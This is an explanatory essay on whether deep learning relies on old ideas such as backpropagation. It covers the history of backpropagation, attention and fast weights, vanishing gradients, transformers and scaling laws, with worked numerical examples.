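# Old ideas and the limits of deep learning: the "one-trick pony" critique examined

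## The 2017 argument, and how a neural network learns

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. The program is a neural network, a function built from layers of simple units, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the well-known AI systems of the past decade, from image recognisers to chatbots, use deep learning. Engineers train them using backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight contributed to it. The procedure became widely known in 1986. Critics have argued that a field that relies on a single method this old may be close to exhausting it. Critics have also argued that systems trained this way can only recombine patterns from their training data.

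### Somers's argument

In *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the writer and programmer James Somers argued that the field of AI might be nearing exhaustion. He reported from Toronto, where a new research institute was forming around the ideas of Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose former students and postdocs ran AI laboratories at Apple, Facebook and OpenAI. Somers equated AI in 2017 with deep learning, and deep learning with backpropagation, which Jon Cohen, a computational psychologist at Princeton, called "what all of deep learning is based on—literally everything". Hinton had published the key paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986, though others had found the mathematics earlier. Computers were not fast enough for the method to work well until 2012, when Hinton and two students used it to train a deep network that beat the best existing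 image-recognition systems. The boom followed. Somers saw it as the delayed result of one old idea, and suggested that it might be the end of a revolution rather than the beginning.

Much of the article's evidence concerns mistakes made by the networks of the day. One program could correctly caption a picture of doughnuts piled on a table, but it captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth "The boy is holding a baseball bat". An image recogniser could fail when a single pixel was changed, and a self-driving car could fail in conditions absent from its training. Somers also wrote that a network might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to learn to recognise them, while Susannah, the two-year-old daughter of a researcher he knew, needed to see only one hot dog.

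The 40 million is more a figure of speech than a measurement, and the comparison slightly overstates the child's advantage, since a two-year-old seeing her first hot dog has already spent two years looking at food, hands and tables. The objection still holds. It concerns what researchers call sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system that needs millions of examples is of little use where only a handful exist.

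The article also drew on what researchers thought of their own field. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto compared deep learning to bridge-building before physics: somebody's bridge falls down, stays up once it has pillars, and pillars become the fashion. Hinton complained that "most conferences consist of making minor variations", when people ought to be asking what the present methods do badly. He had gone further two weeks earlier. According to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), which relayed an interview with the news site Axios, his view of backpropagation was "throw it all away and start again", although other scientists at the same conference expected the method to keep a core role. Part of his doubt was biological: WPI, a university in Massachusetts, reported that he suspected backpropagation of being too unlike the brain to carry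 the technology further. (Hinton later came to fear the same technology for its growing power, as MIT Sloan reported.)

Others shared the worry. *Deep Learning*, a critique that the New York University psychologist Marcus finished at the end of 2017, opens with a remark by François Chollet, the Google engineer behind the Keras programming library. Chollet thought that on most problems deep learning had transformed, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". He had vision and speech in mind, which limits what the remark can show, because a method can stop improving on speech recognition and still have a long way to go on a problem that nobody has yet tried it on at scale.

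Somers made a more cautious argument than his title suggests. He asked whether researchers had gotten nearly everything they could out of backpropagation, and wrote that if they had, progress might level off.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The strength of the argument depends on what backpropagation does and what it leaves open. Suppose, as in Somers's illustration, that a network has to sort small black-and-white pictures into "hot dog" and "not hot dog". A picture 100 pixels wide and 100 tall becomes 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and each number goes to one unit of the input layer. A few layers of several thousand units each sit above the input layer, and the top layer has two output units, one for each label. Every connection between units has a weight. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results,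 and passes the total through a fixed curve. Without the curve, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the training examples do not specify what their units should do. Some tasks are impossible without them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives the example of detecting whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its centre. No single input carries any evidence about symmetry, so direct connections from input to output cannot solve the task, whatever their strengths. Back-propagation found a solution with two hidden units after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows.

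Training begins with random weights and therefore with bad answers. The loss is a number that measures how bad: in the 1986 paper it is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. For each weight there is a gradient, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. Gradient descent consists of moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

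new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. It applies the chain rule of calculus, starting from the error at the output and reusing at each layer the results from the layer above. Nudging the weights one at a time and rerunning the network would also give the gradients, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for a single step.

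A chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show the arithmetic. The units here are linear, without the curve. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 3, and the target output is 1. The forward calculation gives the hidden unit a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the output a value of 3 × 1 = 3. The loss is half of (3 − 1)², which is 2.

The backward pass starts with the rate at which the loss rises with the output, which is 3 − 1 = 2. The second weight multiplies the hidden unit's value of 1, so its gradient is 2 × 1 = 2. Multiplying the output's rate by the second weight gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the hidden unit, and multiplying that by the input gives the first weight's gradient, 6 × 2 = 12. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.12 and the second by 0.02.

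| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.305 |
| Second weight | 3 | 2.98 | 2.970 |
| Output (target 1) | 3 | 2.26 | 1.81 |
| Loss | 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Too large a step can increase the loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same gradients would move the output past the target to −3.92 and raise the loss to about 12, because a gradient describes the slope only near the current weights.

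In a full network, a unit usually feeds many units above it, so the procedure sums the contributions that come back along all those connections. It then multiplies the sum by the slope of the unit's curve. The descent is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that it rarely got stuck anywhere much worse, and that adding a few connections created paths around the barriers. They also wrote that their procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains, a point that troubled Hinton three decades later.

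Strictly speaking, backpropagation is a way of computing gradients. Engineers separately choose the data, the layout of the layers, the loss, and the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Somers equated deep learning with backpropagation, and he was right that the other parts don't work without it. But equating the two hides how much engineers can change while still using backpropagation to compute the gradients.

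### Learning the examples and learning the task

A falling loss means that a network is doing better on its training examples, but doesn't establish whether it will do well on anything else, which is the central question in the debate over pattern matching.

The training distribution is the range of cases that the training examples come from, and how often each kind occurs. For someone who learned to drive in a flat town over one dry summer, it includes many roundabouts, a little rain and no ice. Generalisation is getting cases right that were not among the examples. A child who has practised addition on a few dozen sums and then correctly adds 47 + 38, which was not one of them, has generalised. Memorisation is storing the examples themselves. A pupil who has learned last year's exam answers by heart will score full marks on last year's paper but may fail this year's. A network that has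 memorised and one that has generalised can have the same loss on the training examples, so researchers hold some cases back from training and test on those.

Rumelhart and colleagues included such a test. They drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total, and turned them into 104 facts, each made of a person, a relationship and a second person. Given "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to switch on the output units for Colin's two aunts. After 1,500 training sweeps through 100 of the facts, it completed the other four correctly. Hinton argued in *Learning distributed representations of concepts* that a method that only recorded which inputs and outputs had occurred together would do badly on this task. In the four test cases, the first person had appeared during training only with people other than the right answer, so simple correlations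 favoured wrong answers.

The hidden units help explain the result. One distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input included none of this information, because it represented each person as a separate unit. The network represented each English person and their Italian counterpart in nearly the same way, so what it learned from one family tree could apply to the other.

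However, four cases is a very small test, and all four came from the same two families as the training facts. The network had generalised only within its training distribution. It had no input units for a third family, so the experiment could not show whether it had learned what an aunt is or just the structure of these two trees.

### How engineers make a language model today

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a 2017 design in which each token's representation draws on the tokens before it, using weightings that the network computes anew for each text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next,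 so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a transformer with 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers and 33 trillion tokens of training text. Companies seldom publish the exact mix of their training data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a much smaller, fully open model, lists web text, mathematics and code. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 also lists private datasets and synthetic data generated by other models.

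Further training then turns the text predictor into a usable system. DeepSeek made a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist trained first on selected examples and then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs. Backpropagation supplies the gradients throughout, and DeepSeek's engineers redesigned the connections between layers partly to keep the numbers stable during backpropagation. Somers's premise about dependence on backpropagation therefore still holds in 2026.

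### Three claims in one phrase

The "one-trick pony" critique combines three claims that need separate evidence, because any one could be true while the other two were false. The first, that the ideas are old, is about history. The second, that old ideas must soon run out, is a forecast. The third is about what training produces. It holds that the networks learn only pattern matching or, as Somers wrote, that they are "just thoughtless fuzzy pattern recognizers".

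A method's age is a poor guide to whether it is exhausted. Backpropagation is the best example, since it was already a quarter of a century old in 2011 and most of its successes were still to come. Joshua Tenenbaum, a prominent AI researcher whom Somers interviewed, found this history encouraging because his own group's ideas did not work yet either. Robert Wright, who first interviewed Hinton in 1983, writes in a book extract in Fortune (2026) that the power of today's language models was "implicit in the approach he was advocating", though only vaguely, and that nobody fully grasped this until much later. A young method can also stall, because if progress depends on the supply of text or affordable chips, a shortage will stop it regardless of the algorithm's age.

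The age of backpropagation also doesn't settle whether neural networks only match patterns. Backpropagation determines how the weights change, and many different sets of weights can give the same low loss. Some of them amount to a table of stored answers and others to a general rule, and a training procedure of any age might arrive at either. Even if networks only match patterns, progress need not plateau. A system that only recombined what was in its data could keep becoming more useful for as long as engineers kept widening the data, while a system that had learned general rules could stall because the next improvement cost too much.

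Somers offers different evidence for each of the three claims. The date of the 1986 paper supports only the claim about age. The toothbrush caption and the single altered pixel support the claim about pattern matching, but only for the image systems of 2017. He based the forecast on Hinton's impression of what people were presenting at conferences, without measurements of the rate of progress. No general plateau came in the years that followed, but the failed forecast does not settle whether the networks were doing more than matching patterns. Connecting the three claims requires assuming that tinkering cannot deepen a shallow kind of learning, and that a new idea on the scale of backpropagation is needed.

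## The case that today's methods are old

Somers dated his one trick, backpropagation, to 1986, but it is older than that, and most of the other parts of a language model have ancestors from before 1993. In its strongest form, the view is that researchers had published every important mechanism in today's models by the early 1990s and lacked only computers and data.

### Backpropagation before 1986

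Backpropagation is a special case of the reverse mode of differentiation, a method that works back from the result of a long calculation to find how much each number in it affected the result. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes the two as essentially equivalent for a network and its loss. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, found independent inventors in several fields from the 1960s onwards. The best known is Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, who had the idea in 1970. He wanted to know how a computer's small rounding errors at each step add up in the final answer. A gradient similarly measures how a small change in a weight affects the loss. But Linnainmaa did not present his method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little notice until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank also credits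 Gerardi Ostrowski, who worked on models of chemical processes, with finding the method about five years before Linnainmaa.

By the early 1980s, researchers also knew that the method required little computation. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times the work of computing the function alone, regardless of how many variables the function has.

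Paul Werbos brought the method to neural networks. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model*, Werbos (1988) dates his general formulation to 1974, the year of his Harvard doctorate. According to Liu's *The Backstory of Backpropagation*, which draws on old interviews, Werbos was trying to turn Freud's idea of "psychic energy" into mathematics. His thesis committee first doubted that the method would work, and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard PhD. Marvin Minsky, the most prominent AI researcher he approached, declined to support him, saying everybody knew that a neuron either fires or doesn't. A unit that jumps straight from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the chain rule has nothing to pass back. Liu thinks this picture of the neuron may be one reason the network builders of the 1960s missed backpropagation.

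Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation in 1982, starting from a learning rule for networks with a single layer. Hinton told him it wouldn't work, and returned to it only after more than a year of failing to get good results from a rival design, the Boltzmann machine. The 1986 paper acknowledges that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants, but cites neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. The omission still caused trouble decades later, when Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, published a long complaint that the 2019 Honda Prize credited Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) carried Hinton's reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He claimed to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, as the family-tree network did.

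Liu distinguishes priority (having an idea first) from paternity (being the person later researchers got it from). He credits Linnainmaa with only priority, Rumelhart with only paternity, and Werbos with both. The argument about old ideas depends on priority, which strengthens Somers's case because 16 years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the 1986 paper, and another 26 before the image-recognition result of 2012.

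Rumelhart and colleagues also used several techniques that engineers still use in some form. They added part of each weight change to the next (momentum), shrank every weight slightly after each update (weight decay), and allowed connections to skip layers. They also showed how to train a network that reads a sequence by treating each time step as another layer.

### The ancestry of the other parts

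Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described next-word prediction in a 1948 paper. His method was to open a book at random, pick a word, turn to another page, read until the word came up again, and write down the word that followed it. Repeating this produced a passage that began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". The paper also defines entropy, the average negative logarithm of a probability, which is the basis of cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss.

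Reinforcement learning for language models goes back to Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper. In 1992 he published a rule for training networks that choose at random among possible actions. After each attempt, the rule changes the weights so that the choices just made become more probable in proportion to the score they received. Methods of this kind are called policy gradients. The mixture of experts, in which a small network selects which of several specialist networks should handle each input, dates from a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton.

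A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which helps keep gradients from vanishing as they pass back through many layers. Liu found one in a diagram in a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of an early neural network called the perceptron. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, gave a mathematical reason for such connections in his 1991 diploma thesis. Distillation means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. The computer scientist Andreas Maier, in *Five Months in Munich* (2026), traces it to a 1991 report in which Schmidhuber compressed a "chunker" network into an "automatizer" that also had to keep its old skills.

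| Component | Early source | What others added later |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970; Werbos, 1974; Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | Software that works out the gradients of any network automatically; chips that do the arithmetic in parallel |
| Next-word prediction and cross-entropy | Shannon, 1948 | Neural networks in place of counted frequencies; trillions of tokens of text |
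| Attention | Schmidhuber, 1991, in a form without softmax | Softmax; several attention operations side by side; a full design built around them, in 2017 |
| Residual connections | Rosenblatt, 1962, as a diagram; Hochreiter, 1991, with a reason | Feedforward networks with over a hundred layers, from 2015 |
| Mixture of experts | Jacobs and colleagues, 1991 | Routing that runs only a few experts for each token, which saves compute |
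| Distillation | Schmidhuber, 1991 | Very large teachers; a single student that learns from several specialists |
| Policy gradients | Williams, 1992 | Scores from a model of human preferences; scores from automatic checkers |

Some entries in the middle column are stronger precedents than others. The loss function still uses Shannon's logarithm, and Williams's rule is easy to recognise in current training methods. Rosenblatt drew a residual connection but never trained a network by gradient descent, so he could not have discovered what the connection is good for. Attention is the hardest case to judge, because the 1991 method is provably the same as one form of attention, but not the form that most language models use.

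### Fast weights and linear attention

Attention is the operation by which each token in a transformer draws on the tokens before it. The model computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, from each token: a key, a value and a query. Roughly, the key is the label on a folder, the value is what the folder holds, and the query is a search request. The model compares the current query with every stored key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The output is the average of the values, weighted accordingly.

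Most networks keep their weights fixed once training ends. In the fast weight programmer, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, one network keeps changing the weights of a second network as the input arrives, and those changing weights serve as a short-term memory. Gradient descent trains the first network to make useful changes. Each change is an outer product, the grid of numbers made by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another.

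Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out why the two procedures match when the softmax is removed. With keys k, values v, a query q, and ⊗ for the outer product, the output is:

v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁⊗k₁ + v₂⊗k₂ + …) q

The left side is attention without softmax, which compares the query with each key and uses the scores to weight the values. The right side is fast weight programming, which adds the outer product of value and key to a matrix as each token comes in, then applies the matrix to the query. The two sides are equal because regrouping the multiplications does not change the result.

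Suppose the model has stored the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). The memory starts at (0, 0). The first pair adds 5 × (1, 0) and the second adds 7 × (0, 1), which leaves (5, 7). The dot product of this memory with the query (1, 0) is 5 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 5. Attention without softmax, which researchers call linear attention, gets the same result by comparing the query with each key. The query scores 1 against the first key and 0 against the second, and 1 × 5 + 0 × 7 is again 5.

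Softmax attention starts from the same scores but turns them into shares of about 0.73 and 0.27, so it returns 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 7, or about 5.54. (Real transformers scale the scores down first, which would make the result about 5.66.) The older method looks better on this example because it returns exactly 5, the value stored under (1, 0). The comparison changes if we add a third pair with the value 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with both of the other keys.

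| Stored pairs | Query | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | (1, 0) | 5 | 5.54 |
| Two | (10, 0) | 50 | 5.00 |
| Three | (1, 0) | 5.6 | 4.05 |
| Three | (10, 0) | 56 | 4.93 |

Making the query ten times larger also makes the linear output ten times larger, so the interference from the third pair remains the same proportion of the output. Dividing by the sum of the scores doesn't help, because the result is 3.5 for either query. But softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so the larger query brings its output close to the stored 5. A transformer can learn to make its queries and keys large enough for the precision a task requires.

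The equivalence therefore holds only without the softmax. Schlag and colleagues point out that a fixed matrix can hold at most as many associations without interference as its keys have entries, which here is two. A standard transformer keeps every key and value instead of adding them into one matrix, so its memory grows with the text, and its total computation grows with the square of the text's length. Irie and Gershman (2025) conclude in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that the growing store is worthwhile only with softmax, because without it even an endless list of keys and values is no more powerful than the fixed matrix. They also report that linear transformers largely lag behind standard ones in practice. A smaller difference is that the 1991 version used the current input instead of a separate query.

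Schlag and colleagues did improve the 1991 method. If the model in the two-pair example stores a new value, 9, under the key (1, 0), simple addition leaves 5 + 9 = 14 there. Their version reads the old value first and adds only the difference, so the memory holds 9. They took this correction from a learning rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, 31 years before the method itself. Several recent designs that compete with the standard transformer on computational efficiency, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, are fast weight programmers with other update rules.

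The ideas behind attention also go back further than 1991. Irie and Gershman note that in 1972 Teuvo Kohonen described a memory built from outer products, and that the algebra linking fast weights to attention is the same as in a 1964 result by Mark Aizerman and colleagues. Schmidhuber's 1991 network was new because it learned by gradient descent what to store and under which key, whereas earlier researchers had fixed the rules for storing patterns in advance.

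Schmidhuber is an author of the 2021 paper, and Irie is an author of both, so neither is a neutral account of Schmidhuber's place in history. This matters little for the equivalence, which anyone can check in a few lines of algebra. But the algebra can establish only that the 1991 report came first. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues with showing the link between fast weights and attention, and by then researchers were already using attention to aid translation networks. Because the link was noticed after attention was in use, the equivalence is not evidence that the 1991 report led to the transformer.

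### Munich, 1991

Schmidhuber's claims go well beyond attention. On 18 June 2026 he published *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), a timeline with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI. It traces the current boom to one laboratory at the Technical University of Munich. It dates "the first kind of Transformer" to 26 March 1991, both pretraining and distillation to 30 April, and residual learning to 15 June. For 31 August it lists a paper on setting two networks against each other, an approach that others later used to generate images. Ha writes that "virtually every core building block" of modern systems appeared within those few months. Schmidhuber had made much the same case in *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990-1991*, first published in 2019.

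The phrase about the first transformer is accurate only for linear transformers. The pretraining claim rests on a stack of networks, each of which learned to predict its next input and passed up only the inputs it failed to predict. This method shares little with language model pretraining besides prediction.

Maier accepts most of the priority claims but objects to what they leave out. He says the 2017 transformer paper combined attention, normalisation, information about word order, a training recipe and a hardware-friendly layout in a way that worked on real text. Residual learning developed from Hochreiter's thesis through the LSTM (a 1997 network that reads a sequence one step at a time) and Highway Networks (May 2015) to ResNet (December 2015), which made it standard in computer vision. Maier estimates that getting from the Munich reports to robust systems took about 25 years, several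 generations of hardware and the work of thousands of researchers. He also grants that nobody in 1991 could have run the decisive experiments. Schmidhuber himself says compute was millions of times more expensive then.

In 1991 nobody could tell which of the many ideas in circulation would work at scale. Hinton still preferred Boltzmann machines to backpropagation in 1995, but today's language models don't use Boltzmann machines. A 2026 list of the early ideas behind today's methods includes only those that succeeded, so it makes the knowledge of 1991 look more complete than it was. A large part of the work was finding out which ideas to keep, and that took later experiments.

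### New data instead of new ideas

In *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), the AI researcher Jack Morris attributes progress to new sources of data rather than new ideas. He names four breakthroughs behind modern language models and pairs each with a source of data it opened up. Deep networks used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in 2012, and transformers used the text of the web from 2017. Reinforcement learning from human feedback used people's judgements of which answers were better. The reasoning models of 2024 learned from what Morris calls verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. He argues that the mechanisms behind all four existed in the 1990s or earlier, citing Shannon's work for pretraining and the policy gradients of 1992 for the rest. In his view, research since then has mostly made models cheaper. He expects the next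 breakthrough to come from another untapped source of data, perhaps video or robots.

Morris mistakenly believed that learning from human feedback first appeared in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. Paul Christiano and colleagues had published it in 2017. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and asked which was better. They then trained a network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT applied the procedure to the replies of a large language model. The correction helps Morris's case by putting five years between the method and the breakthrough, but it also dates the method later than the 1990s. He could reply that the method is still old because it combines policy gradients with a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952.

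His main evidence that data matters more than design is an experiment in which researchers spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer and roughly matched the transformer's performance on the same data. He infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. The result is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that two good designs can perform about equally well. The choice of design can still matter a great deal, since linear transformers do worse than standard ones. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the overall progress came from data and how much from algorithms.

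Morris also treats an idea as old if its mechanism was in print by the 1990s, but a data source as new when somebody first uses it at scale. Compilers and calculators are older than policy gradients, and the web was full of text long before 2017. All four breakthroughs would contain new ideas if he dated ideas by their first use at scale, and several would contain no new data if he dated data sources by when they first existed.

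### How coarsely to describe an idea

Morris's dates, like others in this history, depend on how much detail the description of an idea includes. Attention was known by 1972 if it means storing pairs of patterns and retrieving one by its likeness to the other. It dates from 1991 if it means a network that learns what to store, and from the translation networks of 2014 if the description includes softmax shares over the words of a text. A model built almost entirely from attention dates from 2017. All four descriptions are true of a current language model. A still broader description would cover the whole field and imply that machine learning has had no new idea for more than two centuries. Irie and Gershman remark that linear regression, which Legendre published in 1805, is mathematically a shallow neural network.

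Published lists of breakthroughs vary for this reason. Ha's list covers Munich's discoveries and ends in 1991. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) covers much of the same history with six landmarks, from 1950s neural networks to 2024's reasoning models, and three of them date from 2017 or later. The essay is about how much of a new paradigm AI would need to reach human-level ability, and the answer clearly depends on whether something like the transformer counts as a new paradigm or as a rearrangement of old parts.

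One way to choose the level of detail for comparing methods, without looking at the dates first, is to ask whether an old method would match its modern counterpart if an engineer built it exactly as its author described, using modern computers and data. Backpropagation passes this test because the 1986 procedure would give the same gradients as current software. Shannon's measure of a prediction's quality also passes. The fast weight programmer fails, since even its improved descendants needed further changes to compete with standard attention, and so does Rosenblatt's diagram. By this test, the basic way networks learn is old, but much of their design is newer.

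How coarsely we describe ideas also matters for Somers's forecast. If we describe them coarsely enough to conclude that new ones have stopped appearing, we must also conclude that they stopped before 1993, earlier than the image recognisers of 2012 and every large language model.

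## The case that new techniques made the difference

The opposing view is that the 1986 procedure failed on networks with many layers, and that fixing it took inventions nobody could have derived from the original paper. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that people had long suspected deeper networks would be more powerful, and that building them took "a series of advances in both architecture and training procedures". The three have an interest in this account, as Schmidhuber has in his, but they can point to a specific fault in the 1986 procedure.

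### The vanishing gradient

At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the connecting weights and by the slope of each unit's activation function. The 1986 paper used the sigmoid, which turns any total input into a value between 0 and 1. If its output is s, its slope is s(1 − s), which is never more than 0.25. Weights aside, ten layers therefore shrink the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth of its original size. The weights in the first layers then stay close to their random starting values while the top layers learn. A larger learning rate doesn't help, because the top layers would overshoot.

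Larger weights can offset the shrinkage, but only within a narrow range. A weight of 4 cancels a slope of 0.25, while a weight of 8 doubles the signal at every layer, making it about a thousand times larger after ten layers. Large weights also push units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is even smaller.

Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient problem in 1991. The LSTM eased it for networks that process sequences, but feedforward networks with a hundred layers didn't appear until 2015. The 24-year gap is good evidence that the solutions weren't obvious, although slow computers also held back the experiments.

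### Four cures

Better initialisation came first. From 2006, engineers trained one layer to produce features from which a network could reconstruct the input, then trained a second layer on those features, and so on, before running backpropagation through the whole stack. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit this preparation with overcoming "the accepted wisdom that deep nets were hard to train". Choosing the size of the random weights by formula takes less computation. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of typical size 1. If the random weights also have typical size 1, the total is typically about √1000, or 32, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Weights of typical size 1/√1000, about 0.03, keep the total at about 1. Xavier Glorot and Bengio published a rule of this kind in 2010.

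The rectified linear unit replaces the sigmoid with a simpler curve that outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is exactly 1 for any positive total, so the curve no longer shrinks the signal, however many layers there are. But a unit with a negative total passes nothing back, and a unit whose total is negative for every example stops learning. Neuroscientists had long hypothesised such units, and some earlier networks used them. The discovery was that they made deep networks easy to train without the layer-by-layer preparation. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call this "an unexpected and pleasant surprise".

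Initialisation controls the size of the totals only at the start, because training then changes the weights. Normalisation rescales the totals at every step. If a unit's totals for three examples are 20, 30 and 40, the sigmoid's slope is about two billionths at 20 and even smaller at the other two. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.2, 0 and 1.2, where the slopes are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.18. Transformers normalise across the numbers that represent a single token instead of across examples.

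With a residual connection, a layer passes on x + f(x) instead of f(x), which *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives as the standard update in a transformer. Its derivative is

1 + f′(x)

For two layers with slopes a and b, the product is (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. The 1 comes from the route that bypasses both layers, so the signal gets through even when a and b are tiny. Without the skip connections, only ab would remain.

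| Layer, ignoring weights except in the last two rows | Factor per layer | Signal after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid at its steepest | 0.25 | 0.00000095 |
| Sigmoid, total of 2 | 0.105 | 0.00000000016 |
| Rectified linear unit, positive total | 1 | 1 |
| Plain layer with an overall slope of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0000000000001 |
| The same layer with a residual connection | 1.05 | 1.63 |

The 1986 recipe could train networks of moderate depth, so the claim that it did not work on deep networks is too strong. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at Schmidhuber's laboratory trained networks with five hidden layers to read handwritten digits, using plain backpropagation, a graphics card and many distorted training images. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton concede that the image recogniser of 2012 was mostly a design LeCun had been developing for years, with a few novelties such as rectified linear units.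 They credit its victory mainly to a million labelled pictures and the efficient use of graphics chips. The case for new techniques is stronger for networks of 50 or 100 layers, which rely on residual connections.

### Why transformers could use more compute

An LSTM's memory after the 500th token depends on its memory after the 499th, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence. Engineers can train on many texts in parallel, but they can't reduce the number of steps each text takes, so a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once sits idle much of the time.

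In a transformer, the computation at one position doesn't depend on another position's result from the same layer. The whole training text is available from the start, so the network computes its predictions for all 1,000 positions in one pass, while a mask hides later tokens from each position. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. Each attention operation compares about 500,000 pairs of tokens, but the chip can do the comparisons in parallel. This advantage applies to training and to reading a prompt, but a transformer still writes its answer one token at a time.

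Attention also shortens the path that the error signal travels. In an LSTM, the signal from an error at the last of 1,000 tokens passes back through 999 memory updates to reach the first, and any of those updates can weaken the signal. Attention connects the two positions directly.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a 2026 essay on where efficiency gains came from. This complicates Morris's view that new data drove the breakthroughs, because engineers also needed a design that could process the text of the web in a reasonable time.

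### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs in order to predict the loss of a larger one. A common form is:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that scaling can't remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The experiments determine the other constants. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so on a fixed compute budget, doubling the model means halving the data. Loss is higher than it needs to be if the model is too large to train on enough text or too small to make use of the text it is given. The formula gives the split with the lowest predicted loss.

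In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly toward a larger model, about 5.5 times the size, trained on 1.8 times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat one four times its size that had used about the same compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error lasted so long because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because the experiments that could expose it were expensive.

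Scaling laws gave companies a reason to expect a return on a very large training run before paying for it, although they don't change how a network learns, and researchers at Bell Labs were already extrapolating learning curves in 1993. Scaling laws also offered a way to measure, at least for loss, what Somers could only guess at.

### Scores from an automatic checker

In reinforcement learning, a model of human preferences can give a high score to a persuasive but wrong answer. If a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has a set of tests, the verifiers that Morris describes can do the scoring instead.

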